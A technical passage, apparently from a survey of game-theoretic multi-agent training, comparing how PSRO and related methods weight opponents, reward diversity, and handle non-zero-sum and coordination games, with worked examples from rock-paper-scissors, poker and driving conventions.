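training mixture = (1 − γ) × Nash mixture + γ × uniform mixture

If best responses are exact, averaging has no effect until the average crosses into a region with a different best response. In the earlier example with a1 and a3, the average gives a3 a weight of 1 − γ/2, so the best response remains a2 until γ reaches 0.82.

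The average can also miss a better policy that one of the extremes would have found. In game A from the previous section, training finds Z at once only if γ is above 0.8, while in game B γ must be below 2/3, so no single value works in both.

A learned response depends on all the games the network trains on, so a small weight on other opponents could help even when the exact best response stays the same. Lanctot and colleagues intended their minimum weight to help in this way.

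Another compromise is to stop the solver before it reaches equilibrium. Wang and Wellman do this with regularised replicator dynamics. The weights start equal and move towards a Nash mixture, and the solver stops once the players can gain little by switching to another policy in the table.

Suppose the population is rock and paper, and the solver stops when neither player can gain more than 0.3 by switching policies within the population. Paper earns 1 − p against a mixture that plays paper with probability p, and the mixture earns 0 against itself, so the solver stops at p = 0.7. Scissors earns 0.4 against this mixture and paper earns 0.3, so training still finds scissors. The mixture's exploitability is 0.4, compared with 1 for the Nash mixture. But if the solver stopped at a gain of 0.4, p would be 0.6, and the best response would be another copy of paper.

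The threshold is worth tuning because Wang and Wellman generally saw faster progress with training mixtures that were less exploitable than Nash. But a poorly chosen threshold can bring back repeated policies.

### Giving a new policy a history

Early stopping still solves each payoff table separately. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) treats weighting as one continuous process in which new policies occasionally arrive. It builds on Online Double Oracle, a 2022 algorithm that uses multiplicative weights to adjust the mixture after every round of play, regularly looks for new best responses, and resets all the weights to be equal whenever it adds a policy.

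The reset discards all the information in the old weights. It also treats the new policy as if nothing were known about it, although the algorithm chose that policy because it does well against the opponent's past play. Virtual Double Oracle instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start.

This doesn't require replaying the earlier rounds. Payoffs are averages over the opponent's mixture, so a policy's total payoff over τ rounds equals τ times its payoff against the opponent's average play. When a policy joins, the weights become:

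weight of policy i ∝ e^(η × τ × payoff of i against the opponent's average play ÷ β)

Here η is the learning rate. The discount, β, is 1 in Virtual Double Oracle itself, and Wang and colleagues also test other values.

Suppose a player has rock and scissors, and the opponent's average play has been 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Against this average, rock scores −0.1, scissors −0.2 and the newcomer, paper, 0.3. With η = 0.1 and τ = 20, the new weights are:

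| Discount | Rock | Scissors | Paper (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| β = 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| β = 10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| β infinite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A very small β puts all the weight on the policy that does best against the opponent's past play, as fictitious play does. An infinite β gives the uniform reset of Online Double Oracle.

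### What the convergence bounds promise

Let k be the number of policies in the larger of the two players' final populations, and T the number of rounds. Online Double Oracle's exploitability is at most a constant times √(k ln k / T). Virtual Double Oracle's is at most a constant times √(k/T), which removes the factor of √(ln k). When k is 130, that factor is about 2.2, though the constants in the two bounds also differ.

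The improvement comes from avoiding resets. After a reset, the best of K policies has only 1/K of the weight, which adds ln K to the bound. As the population grows from 1 to k, these terms add up to roughly k ln k. In Virtual Double Oracle, a new policy that takes a share q of the weight adds ln(1/(1 − q)). In the example, Paper takes a share of 0.55 and adds 0.80, while a reset to three equal weights adds 1.10. If no new policy takes more than 90% of the weight, each adds at most 2.3, and the total grows only in proportion to k.

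The bounds have several conditions. The result for Online Double Oracle requires its own schedule for learning rates and for finding new responses. For Virtual Double Oracle:

- payoffs must be exact and lie between −1 and 1
- policies must stay in the population once they join
- the learning rate must be fixed at a value that suits k and T
- the newcomers' total cost must be at most a fixed multiple of k

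The experiments support the last condition, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The O(√(k/T)) bound also covers only opponents who use policies the run has found, so an undiscovered policy could still exploit the mixture badly. In addition, k can be very large, as in the bigger-number game.

With a finite discount β of at least 1, the rate is still O(√(k/T)) under the same kind of condition. The constant grows with √β if the total cost is fixed. But changing β also changes that cost, so the theorem doesn't show which discount is best.

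### Why noisy responses favoured flatter weights

Wang and colleagues tested the discounts in small games where they could compute exact best responses. In every version, new policies respond to the opponent's average play since the start, so the discount affects which policies are found only by changing what the players did in earlier rounds. The researchers measured the exploitability of each run's average play and of the Nash mixture of the policies it found.

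Retaining past information usually helped when best responses were exact. In Kuhn poker with β = 1 or 2, the Nash mixture's exploitability reached almost zero after about 20 best-response searches, compared with about 55 for the uniform reset. In Leduc poker, β = 1 did best on both measures among the multiplicative-weights methods. In four-card Goofspiel, β = 1 produced the best population but β = 50 produced the best average play, another sign that good training weights and good output weights can differ.

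They then made the best responses imperfect in two ways. In one test, each decision in the new policy had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal move. In the other, the new policy was an exact best response to only 10 policies sampled from the opponent's average play. In both tests, β = 50 gave less exploitable average play than β = 2 in Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and β = 1 did worse than the uniform reset. In Kuhn poker, β = 2 still did better.

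Their explanation is that full history puts too much weight on early, noisy responses. The effect of a small payoff difference grows with the number of rounds. With their learning rate of 1/11, a policy that is ahead by 0.01 per round for 11,000 rounds gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of its rival when β = 1, but only 1.22 times when β = 50. If the population consists of imperfect policies, concentrating on the one that looks best so far may leave the player vulnerable to whatever exploits that policy.

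The experiments support this explanation but don't separate it from other possible ones. In the noisy games, Wang and colleagues tried only two discounts besides the extremes, and chose the better one after seeing the results. Payoffs were still exact, so the tests don't cover the sampling error that a large PSRO run would add. A designer with a new game would need to choose β in advance or tune it on similar games.

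### When Nash weights settle on the newest policy

Nash weights can become so concentrated that PSRO turns into self-play against the latest policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this often happens when a language model writes the policies. In the paper's method, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new response as a Python program, from a prompt describing the existing policies. The method then scores the program against the Nash mixture, and in some versions the model revises it.

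The experiments tested the method on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, where a good program looks for patterns in its opponent's moves. The test opponents were 43 programs from past competitions. A policy's score is its average winnings against them minus its largest loss to any one of them.

Long prompts are hard for the model to use, so Hennes and colleagues tried including only the five policies with the largest Nash weights, or only those above a minimum weight:

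| What the model reads and does | Top five | Above a minimum weight | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 122 ± 10 | −126 ± 102 | 85 ± 26 |
| Summaries, with revisions | −44 ± 106 | −26 ± 54 | 68 ± 21 |
| Code, one attempt | 31 ± 51 | 7 ± 45 | −54 ± 119 |
| Summaries, one attempt | 56 ± 40 | 47 ± 49 | 64 ± 11 |

The top-five filter beat the minimum-weight filter in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large compared with the spreads. Hennes and colleagues think a plausible reason is that the newest policy often holds most of the Nash weight. The minimum-weight filter would then show the model a single opponent, and the model would write a program that beats that opponent and little else. They did not measure whether this happened.

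The filter changes which opponents the model reads about, but the full Nash mixture still determines each program's score, so this isn't a test of top-k training weights either. When the model wrote from summaries, it did best with no filter.

Language models can also write the weighting rule, as in the program search by Li and colleagues, but that work doesn't compare weights in isolation either.

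### Training a single policy instead

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a population is worth training. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption with policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust one network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers had often dismissed these methods for games with hidden information because self-play tends to cycle.

Rudolph and colleagues favour methods that raise the expected score, keep the policy fairly random and limit the size of each change to it. The randomness that PSRO gets by mixing several policies can then come from within one policy. They suspected that earlier studies had simply tuned these methods badly. They tuned them with more pressure towards randomness than is usual in single-agent problems.

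The study compared seven algorithms on five games. For each combination, it tried 50 settings with three runs each, then gave the best five settings ten new runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps. The three general-purpose policy-gradient methods did best, and about equally well.

PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In the version of Hex where players can't see each other's moves, several settings reached an equilibrium in only some runs. In direct matches, the policy-gradient method PPO beat PSRO in all five games, by an average of 0.28 to 0.49 points per match. NFSP, which uses equal weights where PSRO uses Nash weights, also beat PSRO in all five, by 0.21 to 0.46. The two methods differ in much more than their weights, so this result can't be attributed to the weights.

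The short runs may have especially disadvantaged PSRO, which needs a new round of training for every policy. Zhang and colleagues trained each policy for 2.4 million steps in Goofspiel, and at that rate ten million steps would be enough for only four policies. The first results in their table are at 19.2 million steps, and by 153.6 million the estimate for Nash weights had fallen by two-thirds. The games are different, so this is only a rough guide to what longer runs might have achieved.

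Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO and acknowledge that one of its many variants might do better. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with more training.

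## Training new policies to be different

A designer can influence what a new policy learns by changing its objective as well as its opponents. Standard PSRO rewards a new policy only for its payoff against the training mixture, so any difference from the existing policies is a by-product. Other methods reward that difference directly.

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, prove a theorem that gives one reason to train new policies to be different. If a population in a symmetric zero-sum game lacks some of the policies used by an equilibrium of the full game, at least one of the missing policies ties with or beats the population's Nash mixture. The equilibrium mixture cannot lose on average, and those of its policies already in the population cannot beat the Nash mixture, so the missing ones must at least break even on average.

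But the best response may be another policy that earns more. In game A, from the section on choosing opponents, training with Nash weights missed the equilibrium policy Z because the next numbered policy earned slightly more. A learner that accepted a slightly lower payoff to be different might have found Z.

Chance alone adds little variety to a population. McAleer and colleagues trained several policies at once against the same Nash mixture, which helps only if the randomness of reinforcement learning makes the policies differ. This method did only slightly better than ordinary PSRO.

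### Building on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash response in the paper that introduced effective diversity. They were concerned that training against the Nash mixture can stop before a population is good at exploiting weak opponents.

The disc game, in which each policy is a point on a disc, illustrates the problem. A point beats any other that is less than half a turn behind it, and the margin grows with both points' distance from the centre. Three evenly spaced points at the same distance behave like rock, paper and scissors. An equal mixture of them ties with every point on the disc, so a learner has nothing to gain by responding to it. But moving all three points twice as far out would make their wins against each other four times as large.

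Rectified Nash response keeps going in this situation. Each round works like this:

1. Compute the Nash mixture of the population.
2. For each policy with positive Nash weight, find the policies that it beats or ties with.
3. Starting from that policy, train a new one against those opponents only, in proportion to their Nash weights.
4. Add all the new policies to the population.

In the disc game, rock trains against scissors and moves outward, so it beats scissors by a larger margin. Balduzzi and colleagues also considered the opposite rule, where each policy trains against the opponents it loses to. Rock would then train against paper and become more like scissors, and all three policies would move towards the centre.

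Their algorithm writes the objective for a new policy v as:

objective = Σ p_i × max(payoff of v against policy i, 0)

Here p_i is the Nash weight of policy i. Because losses count as zero, a policy can specialise without penalty for its weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this objective corresponds to effective diversity.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rule on Blotto with three areas and ten coins, and on a related continuous game called differentiable Lotto. In Lotto, nine customers stand at random points on a square, and each player spreads one unit of resources over several servers. Customers go mostly to the nearest servers. To compare two methods, they let each side play its best mixture against the other side's population, and gave both methods the same number of calls to the training procedure.

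Rectified Nash response beat plain Nash response, uniform weights and self-play over a wide range of budgets in both games. In Lotto, it was also the only method to enlarge the gamescape in every round. The results appear as graphs, without numbers for the size of the lead.

Beating another method's population doesn't show that a population is hard to exploit. This version of Blotto has only 66 possible allocations, so exploitability would have been easy to calculate exactly. The comparison with self-play also depended on which of its policies were included. Balduzzi and colleagues first scored only the final policy, and self-play did worst. When they kept all its policies, self-play slightly outperformed both Nash and uniform training in Blotto but still came last in Lotto.

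They identify two situations in which the rule works badly. If every policy has a narrow weakness that no other policy shares, the population fills up with specialists that each exploit one opponent. If one policy beats all the others, it gets all the Nash weight, and the method turns into self-play against that policy. Perez Nieves and colleagues add that the developers of the StarCraft program AlphaStar found it more important to overcome weaknesses than to build on strengths.

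### How rectified Nash response can miss the equilibrium

McAleer and colleagues showed that the rule can stop before it reaches an equilibrium, even with exact best responses. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with the extra move X, which beats each of the others by 0.4:

1. Starting from rock, the population gains paper and then scissors, just as it does with plain Nash response.
2. The Nash mixture gives each move a third of the weight. Rock beats scissors and ties with itself, so its successor trains against an equal mixture of those two. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and X earns only 0.4, so the best response is another copy of rock.
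3. In the same way, paper's successor is paper and scissors' successor is scissors. The population gains nothing new and the algorithm stops.

The final mixture loses by 0.4 to X. Plain Nash response would have found X at step 2, because X scores 0.4 against the equal mixture of all three original moves, while each of those moves scores 0.

The result depends on whether the learner follows the rule's description or its formula, which differ slightly. In the description, the old policy's results determine the list of opponents before training begins, whereas in the formula the new policy faces everyone but its losses count as zero. Under the formula, X scores 0.4 and each original move scores 1/3, so an exact learner would find X after all. But if X won by only 0.3, the learner would miss it under both versions.

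McAleer and colleagues also tested rectified Nash response on random symmetric games with 60 strategies, where it rarely converged. In three runs on Leduc poker, it never reached low exploitability. They cite an earlier finding by Muller and colleagues that it failed to converge in Kuhn poker. Yao and colleagues later played the final mixtures of several methods against one another in eight-card Goofspiel, and rectified Nash response won only 39% of its games against ordinary PSRO.

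Adding a plain best response to the full Nash mixture in each round, alongside the policies the method already adds, fixes this failure. The convergence proof for double oracle then applies again, because the other policies added each round cannot remove anything the proof needs. The method already trains a new policy for every member of the Nash mixture, so one more training run per round is a small relative increase when the mixture is large.

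### Adding a bonus to the payoff

Later methods usually train one policy against the whole mixture and add a bonus for being different:

objective = payoff against the training mixture + λ × diversity score

λ sets how much payoff the learner gives up for more diversity. At λ = 0, the learner trains an ordinary best response. The methods differ mainly in the diversity score they use.

Diverse-PSRO, by Perez Nieves and colleagues, bases a new policy's bonus on the expected cardinality of the population once that policy is added. The bonus is therefore larger if the policy's results against the listed opponents are unlike those of existing policies.

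Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that fictitious play with this bonus still converges in two-player zero-sum games if λ shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't show that the bonus speeds up learning.

They also state that the best response with the bonus is always unique and always enlarges the gamescape. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors contradicts both claims. Suppose the population already has all three moves. Every policy earns 0 against the Nash mixture, so only the bonus matters. Adding a copy of any one move raises expected cardinality from 1.50 to 1.58, more than adding any mixture of the moves would. The three copies therefore tie as best responses, and none enlarges the gamescape. Expected cardinality is concave in the matrix L from which it is calculated, but not in the new policy, so uniqueness doesn't follow.

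The experiments were more encouraging. Perez Nieves and colleagues used payoff tables from 28 games, including a table of results among 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. With the bonus, exploitability fell almost to zero in nearly all 28, and for AlphaStar this took fewer than 50 policies. Other methods levelled off at a higher exploitability, and Perez Nieves and colleagues think this is because those methods kept finding strategies they already had.

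That explanation implies that the other methods' best responses were inexact. With exact responses, plain Nash training cannot keep repeating policies before it reaches an equilibrium. The results are therefore evidence that a bonus can help when the learner's responses are inexact, as they usually are in large games. They don't show that a bonus would improve on double oracle with exact responses, which are easy to compute from a table of 888 policies.

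**The combined bonus** of Liu, Jia and colleagues rewards a policy for behaving differently from the current Nash mixture and for getting results outside the gamescape, with a separate λ for each term. According to Yao and colleagues, a policy trained with such a bonus provably enlarges the gamescape, but nobody has shown that the population contains an equilibrium once the gamescape stops growing.

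The behavioural term compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action. It is also usually intractable to compute exactly, so implementations estimate it roughly from a neural network's predictions. Yao and colleagues included the combined bonus in their tests on the AlphaStar table, where their own method reached lower exploitability. They left it out of their poker and Goofspiel tests because its code for complex games was not available.

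Yao and colleagues introduced **Policy Space Diversity PSRO**, which rewards distance from the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the population's policies. In practice, the learner is rewarded during each game for the ordinary result and also receives a second reward, which is larger when its action probabilities differ more from those of the nearest mixture that the program has sampled from the hull.

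Yao and colleagues prove that this method has found an equilibrium if it can no longer enlarge the hull. Before it reaches an equilibrium, at least one player has a best response outside its hull. Any policy inside the hull earns a lower payoff than this response and receives no bonus, so the policy that maximises the objective must also be outside. This argument works for every positive λ.

Sampling weakens the guarantee, because a new policy that is already in the hull may get a bonus if the program doesn't sample the mixture closest to it. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of rounds, and a larger hull doesn't always mean lower population exploitability.

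In eight-card Goofspiel, Yao and colleagues' method won 57.8% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO (McAleer and colleagues' method for training several policies in parallel) and 64.2% against rectified Nash response. Win rates in a game with many cycles are only indirect evidence of low exploitability, but Yao and colleagues also measured exploitability exactly in Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, and their method had the lowest in both.

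In the 13-card Goofspiel runs of Zhang and colleagues, the same bonus didn't help training with Nash weights at any of the eight budgets.

### When the bonus is too large

A large λ can lead training to add policies that are different but weak. Suppose the population is rock, paper and scissors, and the full game also includes X and a move that loses to everything else by 1. The table compares three possible additions, using the original three moves as the list of opponents:

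| Addition | Payoff against the Nash mixture | Expected cardinality | Response diversity | Population exploitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of rock | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X | 0.4 | 1.82 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The losing move | −1 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.4 |

X is the only useful addition, but the losing move scores highest on both measures of diversity. With expected cardinality as the bonus, training produces X if λ is below about 3.3 and the losing move if λ is higher. With response diversity as the bonus, the threshold is about 0.56. A value of λ that works with one measure may therefore be far too large for another.

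Using distance from the policy hull avoids the problem in this example. No existing policy plays X or the losing move, so they are equally new and the one with the higher payoff is chosen. In a longer game, though, a policy can move away from the hull by making many unusual moves, some of which may be bad.

Yao and colleagues found that the best value of λ was usually above zero but differed between games, and they offer no rule for choosing it. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method, they used 0.1 for Leduc poker, 0.05 for Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and five-card Goofspiel, and 0.03 for 13-card Goofspiel.

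McAleer and colleagues' theorem shows that some missing equilibrium policy always at least ties with the current Nash mixture, so as a safeguard a designer could reject any new policy that clearly loses to that mixture, however different the policy is. This would rule out the losing move at any λ, but not the copy of rock. A strict cut-off could also reject a useful policy that needed more training.

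### Choosing policies by their effect on exploitability

Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' method from the previous section, chooses among its 16 candidates by their estimated effect on population exploitability, so nobody has to decide how much diversity is worth. In the table above, it would choose X because X is the only addition that lowers the value in the last column.

Training one network for all the candidates reduces the amount of play needed. In 13-card Goofspiel, the candidates share 2.4 million steps of play, an average of 150,000 each. Evaluating them takes another 2.4 million. Each round adds two policies, so the number of steps per added policy is about the same as in ordinary PSRO.

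To evaluate a candidate, the method adds it to a trial population and estimates population exploitability much as Anytime PSRO does, by alternately training an opponent and adjusting the mixture's weights. The estimate is how much the opponent wins at the end. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights 100 times in Leduc poker and 300 times in Goofspiel. A second shared network represents the opponents of all 16 candidates. The chosen candidate joins the population along with its opponent, which has learned to exploit the population's remaining weaknesses.

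A poorly trained opponent can make a useless candidate look good. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues add a correction to the estimate:

score = estimate + (1 − weight on the candidate) × shortfall

The weight is the candidate's share of the final mixture. The shortfall is how much less the new opponent wins against the old population's mixture than an earlier opponent did. Suppose the earlier opponent won 0.30 against the old mixture, while the new opponent wins 0.22 against it and 0.21 against the trial population. The shortfall is then 0.08. If the candidate has 5% of the weight, the final mixture consists almost entirely of old policies, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the weaker opponent. The corrected score is 0.286. If the candidate had 60% of the weight, the corrected score would be 0.242.

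The method keeps the convergence guarantee of Nash training when responses and evaluations are exact. The response to the Nash mixture is always one of the candidates, and it is chosen in any tie for the lowest exploitability. So if no candidate improves the population, the method chooses that response, as double oracle would.

The selection step can choose only among the candidates it receives. In Yao and colleagues' example with strong moves, strong scissors was the better addition for player 1. But player 2 had found only rock and paper, and strong paper, which player 1 already had, beats both. Strong paper was therefore the only best response to any mixture that used both moves, and trying more mixtures wouldn't have helped player 1 until player 2 found scissors. Strong scissors would then be the best response to some mixtures.

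### What the ablations show about diversity

In tests on four small games, Global PSRO's performance fell most when Zhang and colleagues trained only against the Nash mixture or chose among the candidates at random. Random selection is the more informative test because it keeps the same variety of candidates, so it should have worked nearly as well if variety were enough. Most of the gain therefore depended on having both several different candidates and a good way to choose among them.

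Removing the correction for weak opponents also made the results worse. Replacing the estimates with exact values of population exploitability improved the results only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to pick useful candidates in these small games. They may be less reliable in larger games, where the best opponent is harder to train.

Zhang and colleagues then added Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus to the candidates' training. They drew λ at random between 0 and 0.1 and gave it to the network along with the mixture, so candidates differed in how strongly they pursued diversity. The selection step could then reject any that were different but not useful. The change clearly helped in Leduc poker, but gains in the other games were smaller or inconsistent.

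One possible explanation is that the 16 mixtures already produced enough variety in most games. The bonus may have mattered more in Leduc poker because different mixtures led to similar responses there. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the candidates were, so their results can't confirm this.

Global PSRO did not always do best. In Kuhn poker, plain Nash weights could do slightly better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the game's small size, since the population soon covers most of what matters. At the smallest budget in 13-card Goofspiel, the shared-network method NeuPL with α-Rank weights had a lower estimated population exploitability (0.244) than Global PSRO (0.305), but Global PSRO did better at every larger budget.

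### Signs of trouble during training

It is fine for all the Nash weight to be on one policy if that policy is an equilibrium, as X is, or if the game is mostly transitive. But the population may have found only part of a cycle, such as rock and paper without scissors. The payoff table looks the same in both cases, so the designer needs to train new opponents against that policy, preferably from several starting points. If one of them wins clearly, the population is missing something important.

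An opponent's failure to win is weaker evidence than a win, because its training may have gone badly. More matches between the top two or three policies would also help show whether the leader's advantage is only measurement error. If the weight keeps moving to the newest policy and new opponents keep beating it, training against a wider range of mixtures may break the pattern.

**New policies duplicate old ones.** A duplicate has nearly the same row in the payoff table as the old policy. If each match scores 1 or −1, the difference between two entries, each averaged over 1,000 matches, has a standard error of up to about 0.045, so smaller differences could be noise. A new policy can also duplicate a mixture of old ones. Its row will then be close to the gamescape without matching any single row.

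Two policies can have similar payoff rows and still behave differently. For example, scissors and strong scissors get identical results until an opponent plays scissors. Before deleting an apparent duplicate, a designer should compare the two policies' action probabilities in the states they reach and test both against newly trained opponents.

When a new policy duplicates an existing one under Nash weights, its payoff against the training mixture helps to diagnose the cause. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a payoff near zero means either that the population is close to an equilibrium or that the learner failed to find a winning response. Training for longer or from a different starting network can help to distinguish the two. With uniform weights, an exact best response can be a duplicate even when it wins by a large margin, so changing the weights may help more than extra training.

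Diversity can rise without exploitability falling. For example, when the losing move joins rock, paper and scissors, expected cardinality against the original opponents rises from 1.50 to 2.25, while population exploitability stays at 0.4. If new policies often lose to the mixture they trained against, λ is probably too large. If they win but population exploitability still doesn't fall, they may be exploiting flaws that the least exploitable mixture doesn't have.

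Population exploitability is the better measure for the designer to track here, because the exploitability of the Nash mixture can rise even when a new policy is useful. A single round in which population exploitability doesn't fall is not a reason to intervene. In the bigger-number game, every new policy is a necessary step, but population exploitability stays high until the last one is added.

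## Games with more than two players or shared interests

The guarantees of Nash weights described so far depend on there being two players whose payoffs sum to zero. A simple game without that property shows what goes wrong. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left or the right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash otherwise:

| | Left | Right |
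|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Right** | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In another equilibrium, each driver independently chooses a side with equal probability, so they coordinate only half the time and each earns 1/2 on average.

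### Which guarantees fail

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable: if each player takes their strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. This can fail when players share interests. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who follows one can crash into an oncoming driver who follows the other.

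A Nash weight therefore no longer guarantees a payoff. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, point out that the guarantee holds only if everyone plays the same equilibrium, which no player can ensure alone. A driver can still maximise the worst-case payoff by choosing each side half the time. This guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2, but drivers would earn twice as much if they all followed either convention.

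Keeping the payoffs zero-sum doesn't solve the problem once there are three players. Suppose the third player is an insurer who pays the drivers whatever they earn and has no choices to make. The three payoffs sum to zero, but the drivers face the same problem as before.

Exploitability is also a less reliable measure of how good an outcome is in these games. Suppose each driver received 2 when both kept right, and PSRO started with only "left" in each population. The best response to left is left, so training would stop without finding the better convention. Exploitability would be zero because neither driver gains by switching alone.

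The linear program for Nash weights does not apply to these games. Muller and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, and that even approximating one is intractable for some classes of two-player games.

### α-Rank and the response it needs

α-Rank replaces the equilibrium with its random walk between combinations of policies. An arrow leads from one combination to another if only one player's policy differs and that player earns more in the second. The walk moves at random along the arrows, with a small probability of going backwards, and its long-run share of time in each combination gives the weights.

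The backward steps guarantee a single answer. Almost all the weight goes to "sinks", which are groups of combinations that the arrows lead into but never out of. In the driving example, the arrows lead from each crash to both conventions, so by symmetry each convention gets half the weight. These weights apply to combinations, and if each driver instead picked a side independently with equal probability, they would crash half the time again.

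In a symmetric two-player game, the walk can move between single policies instead, usually to one that beats the current policy. But α-Rank can fail in PSRO even when the game is zero-sum and the best responses are exact. Muller and colleagues show this with a game of five policies. With specific numbers in place of their symbols, the row player earns:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
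| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other policy, so α-Rank on the full game puts all its weight on X. Training that starts from C adds D, then A, then B, because each beats the policy that has all the weight at that point. α-Rank then spreads its weight over all four and gives B at least a third. Because C beats B by 100, C earns more than 30 on average against this mixture, while X earns only 0.1. The best response is therefore C, which is already in the population, so training never adds X.

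The problem is that α-Rank depends mainly on who wins, while a best response depends on the margin of victory. Muller and colleagues therefore use a preference-based best response, the policy that beats the largest share of opponents, weighted by α-Rank. X beats all four and scores 1. Each of the others scores less because it can't beat itself, so training now adds X. When each player has a separate population, the score instead counts the combinations in which switching to the new policy would raise that player's payoff.

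PSRO with these responses provably always reaches the sink of a symmetric two-player game, though it may find only a smaller cycle within it. With separate populations, it can get stuck before reaching any sink. Requiring each response to be new and to have a positive score prevents this, and the population eventually contains at least one whole sink.

In some games, such as those where every match ends in a win or a loss, an ordinary reinforcement learner can find a preference-based response by training for the highest win rate. In other games the two objectives can conflict, as they do here.

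Muller and colleagues tested the new response on random games with up to five players and 30 policies per player, so the largest games had more than 24 million combinations of policies. The new response found a larger share of the policies in the sinks than ordinary best responses did. Their poker experiments used ordinary best responses and compared solvers. In two-player Kuhn poker, results improved at about the same rate with α-Rank and Nash weights, and more slowly with uniform weights. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank was fastest, uniform weights were close behind for most of the run, and projected replicator dynamics caught up only late.

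The poker results therefore support using α-Rank to set training weights, as does its strong score in two-player Goofspiel. But the poker results don't test the response that the convergence proofs require.

### Weighting joint choices

Separate mixtures can't represent "both left half the time, both right half the time". A correlated equilibrium can, because it puts weights on whole combinations. A trusted device draws a combination and privately tells each player their part. The weights are a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying:

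Σ (weight of the combination) × (payoff from switching to j − payoff from obeying i) ≤ 0

The sum covers every combination in which the device recommends policy i to that player, and the condition applies to every i and every alternative j. These conditions are linear in the weights, so a correlated equilibrium is much easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

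Marris and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two drivers at a junction. A driver's payoff is 1 for going while the other waits, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. Both wait 83% of the time, they still crash occasionally, and each driver's average payoff is 0. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go raises that average to 1/2. Both drivers have reason to obey it, because a driver told to wait knows the other is about to go.

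There are usually many correlated equilibria, so a solver needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues propose the maximum Gini rule, which chooses the most even weights by minimising the sum of their squares. This always gives a unique answer, but in the original road game, where both conventions are worth 1, it's a bad one:

| Rule | Both left | Both right | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most even weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
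| Highest total payoff | Any share | The rest | 0 |
| Largest loss from disobeying | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Equal weights satisfy the conditions because a driver told to keep left learns nothing about what the other driver will do. The last rule, a variant that Marris and colleagues also define, picks the equilibrium that players have the strongest reason to obey. It gives the sensible answer both here and at the junction.

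Joint PSRO fills a payoff table for all combinations of policies, computes joint weights over them and trains responses to those weights. One version trains a single response for each player to the other players' joint choices. It converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to obey a recommendation before they hear it. The other version trains a separate response for each policy a player might be recommended, and converges to a full correlated equilibrium. Both convergence proofs work like the one for double oracle.

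Marris and colleagues used exact best responses to isolate the effect of the weights. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical precision. The solvers differed most clearly in Trade Comm, where two players with identical payoffs have to agree on a trade. Every solver that computed a valid coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible total payoff, while the usual PSRO solvers did badly. Joint PSRO also reached the best value in Sheriff, a negotiation between a smuggler and an inspector. Maximum Gini weights did well across these games, although they failed in the road example.

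These weights are useful only if the players share a randomizing device and agree on the distribution it samples from. One company could arrange that for its own robots, but a robot meeting an unfamiliar player couldn't rely on it.

### Practising with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner an agent has never played with before. Agents trained by self-play tend to be bad at it because they learn arbitrary conventions, such as which side to pass on, and never train with partners that follow different ones.

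Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play to deal with this. They tested it in a simulator based on the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. The method has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
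2. Freeze these 96 partners and train one new agent with them, choosing partners with equal probability.

The separate runs provide different conventions, and the saved versions different levels of skill. The output is a single agent that can use its memory to adapt to its partner during a game.

Two-thirds of the training weight goes to partners that are untrained or half-trained. Strouse and colleagues tested whether these help by training another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows average deliveries per game:

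| Test partner | All 96 partners | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

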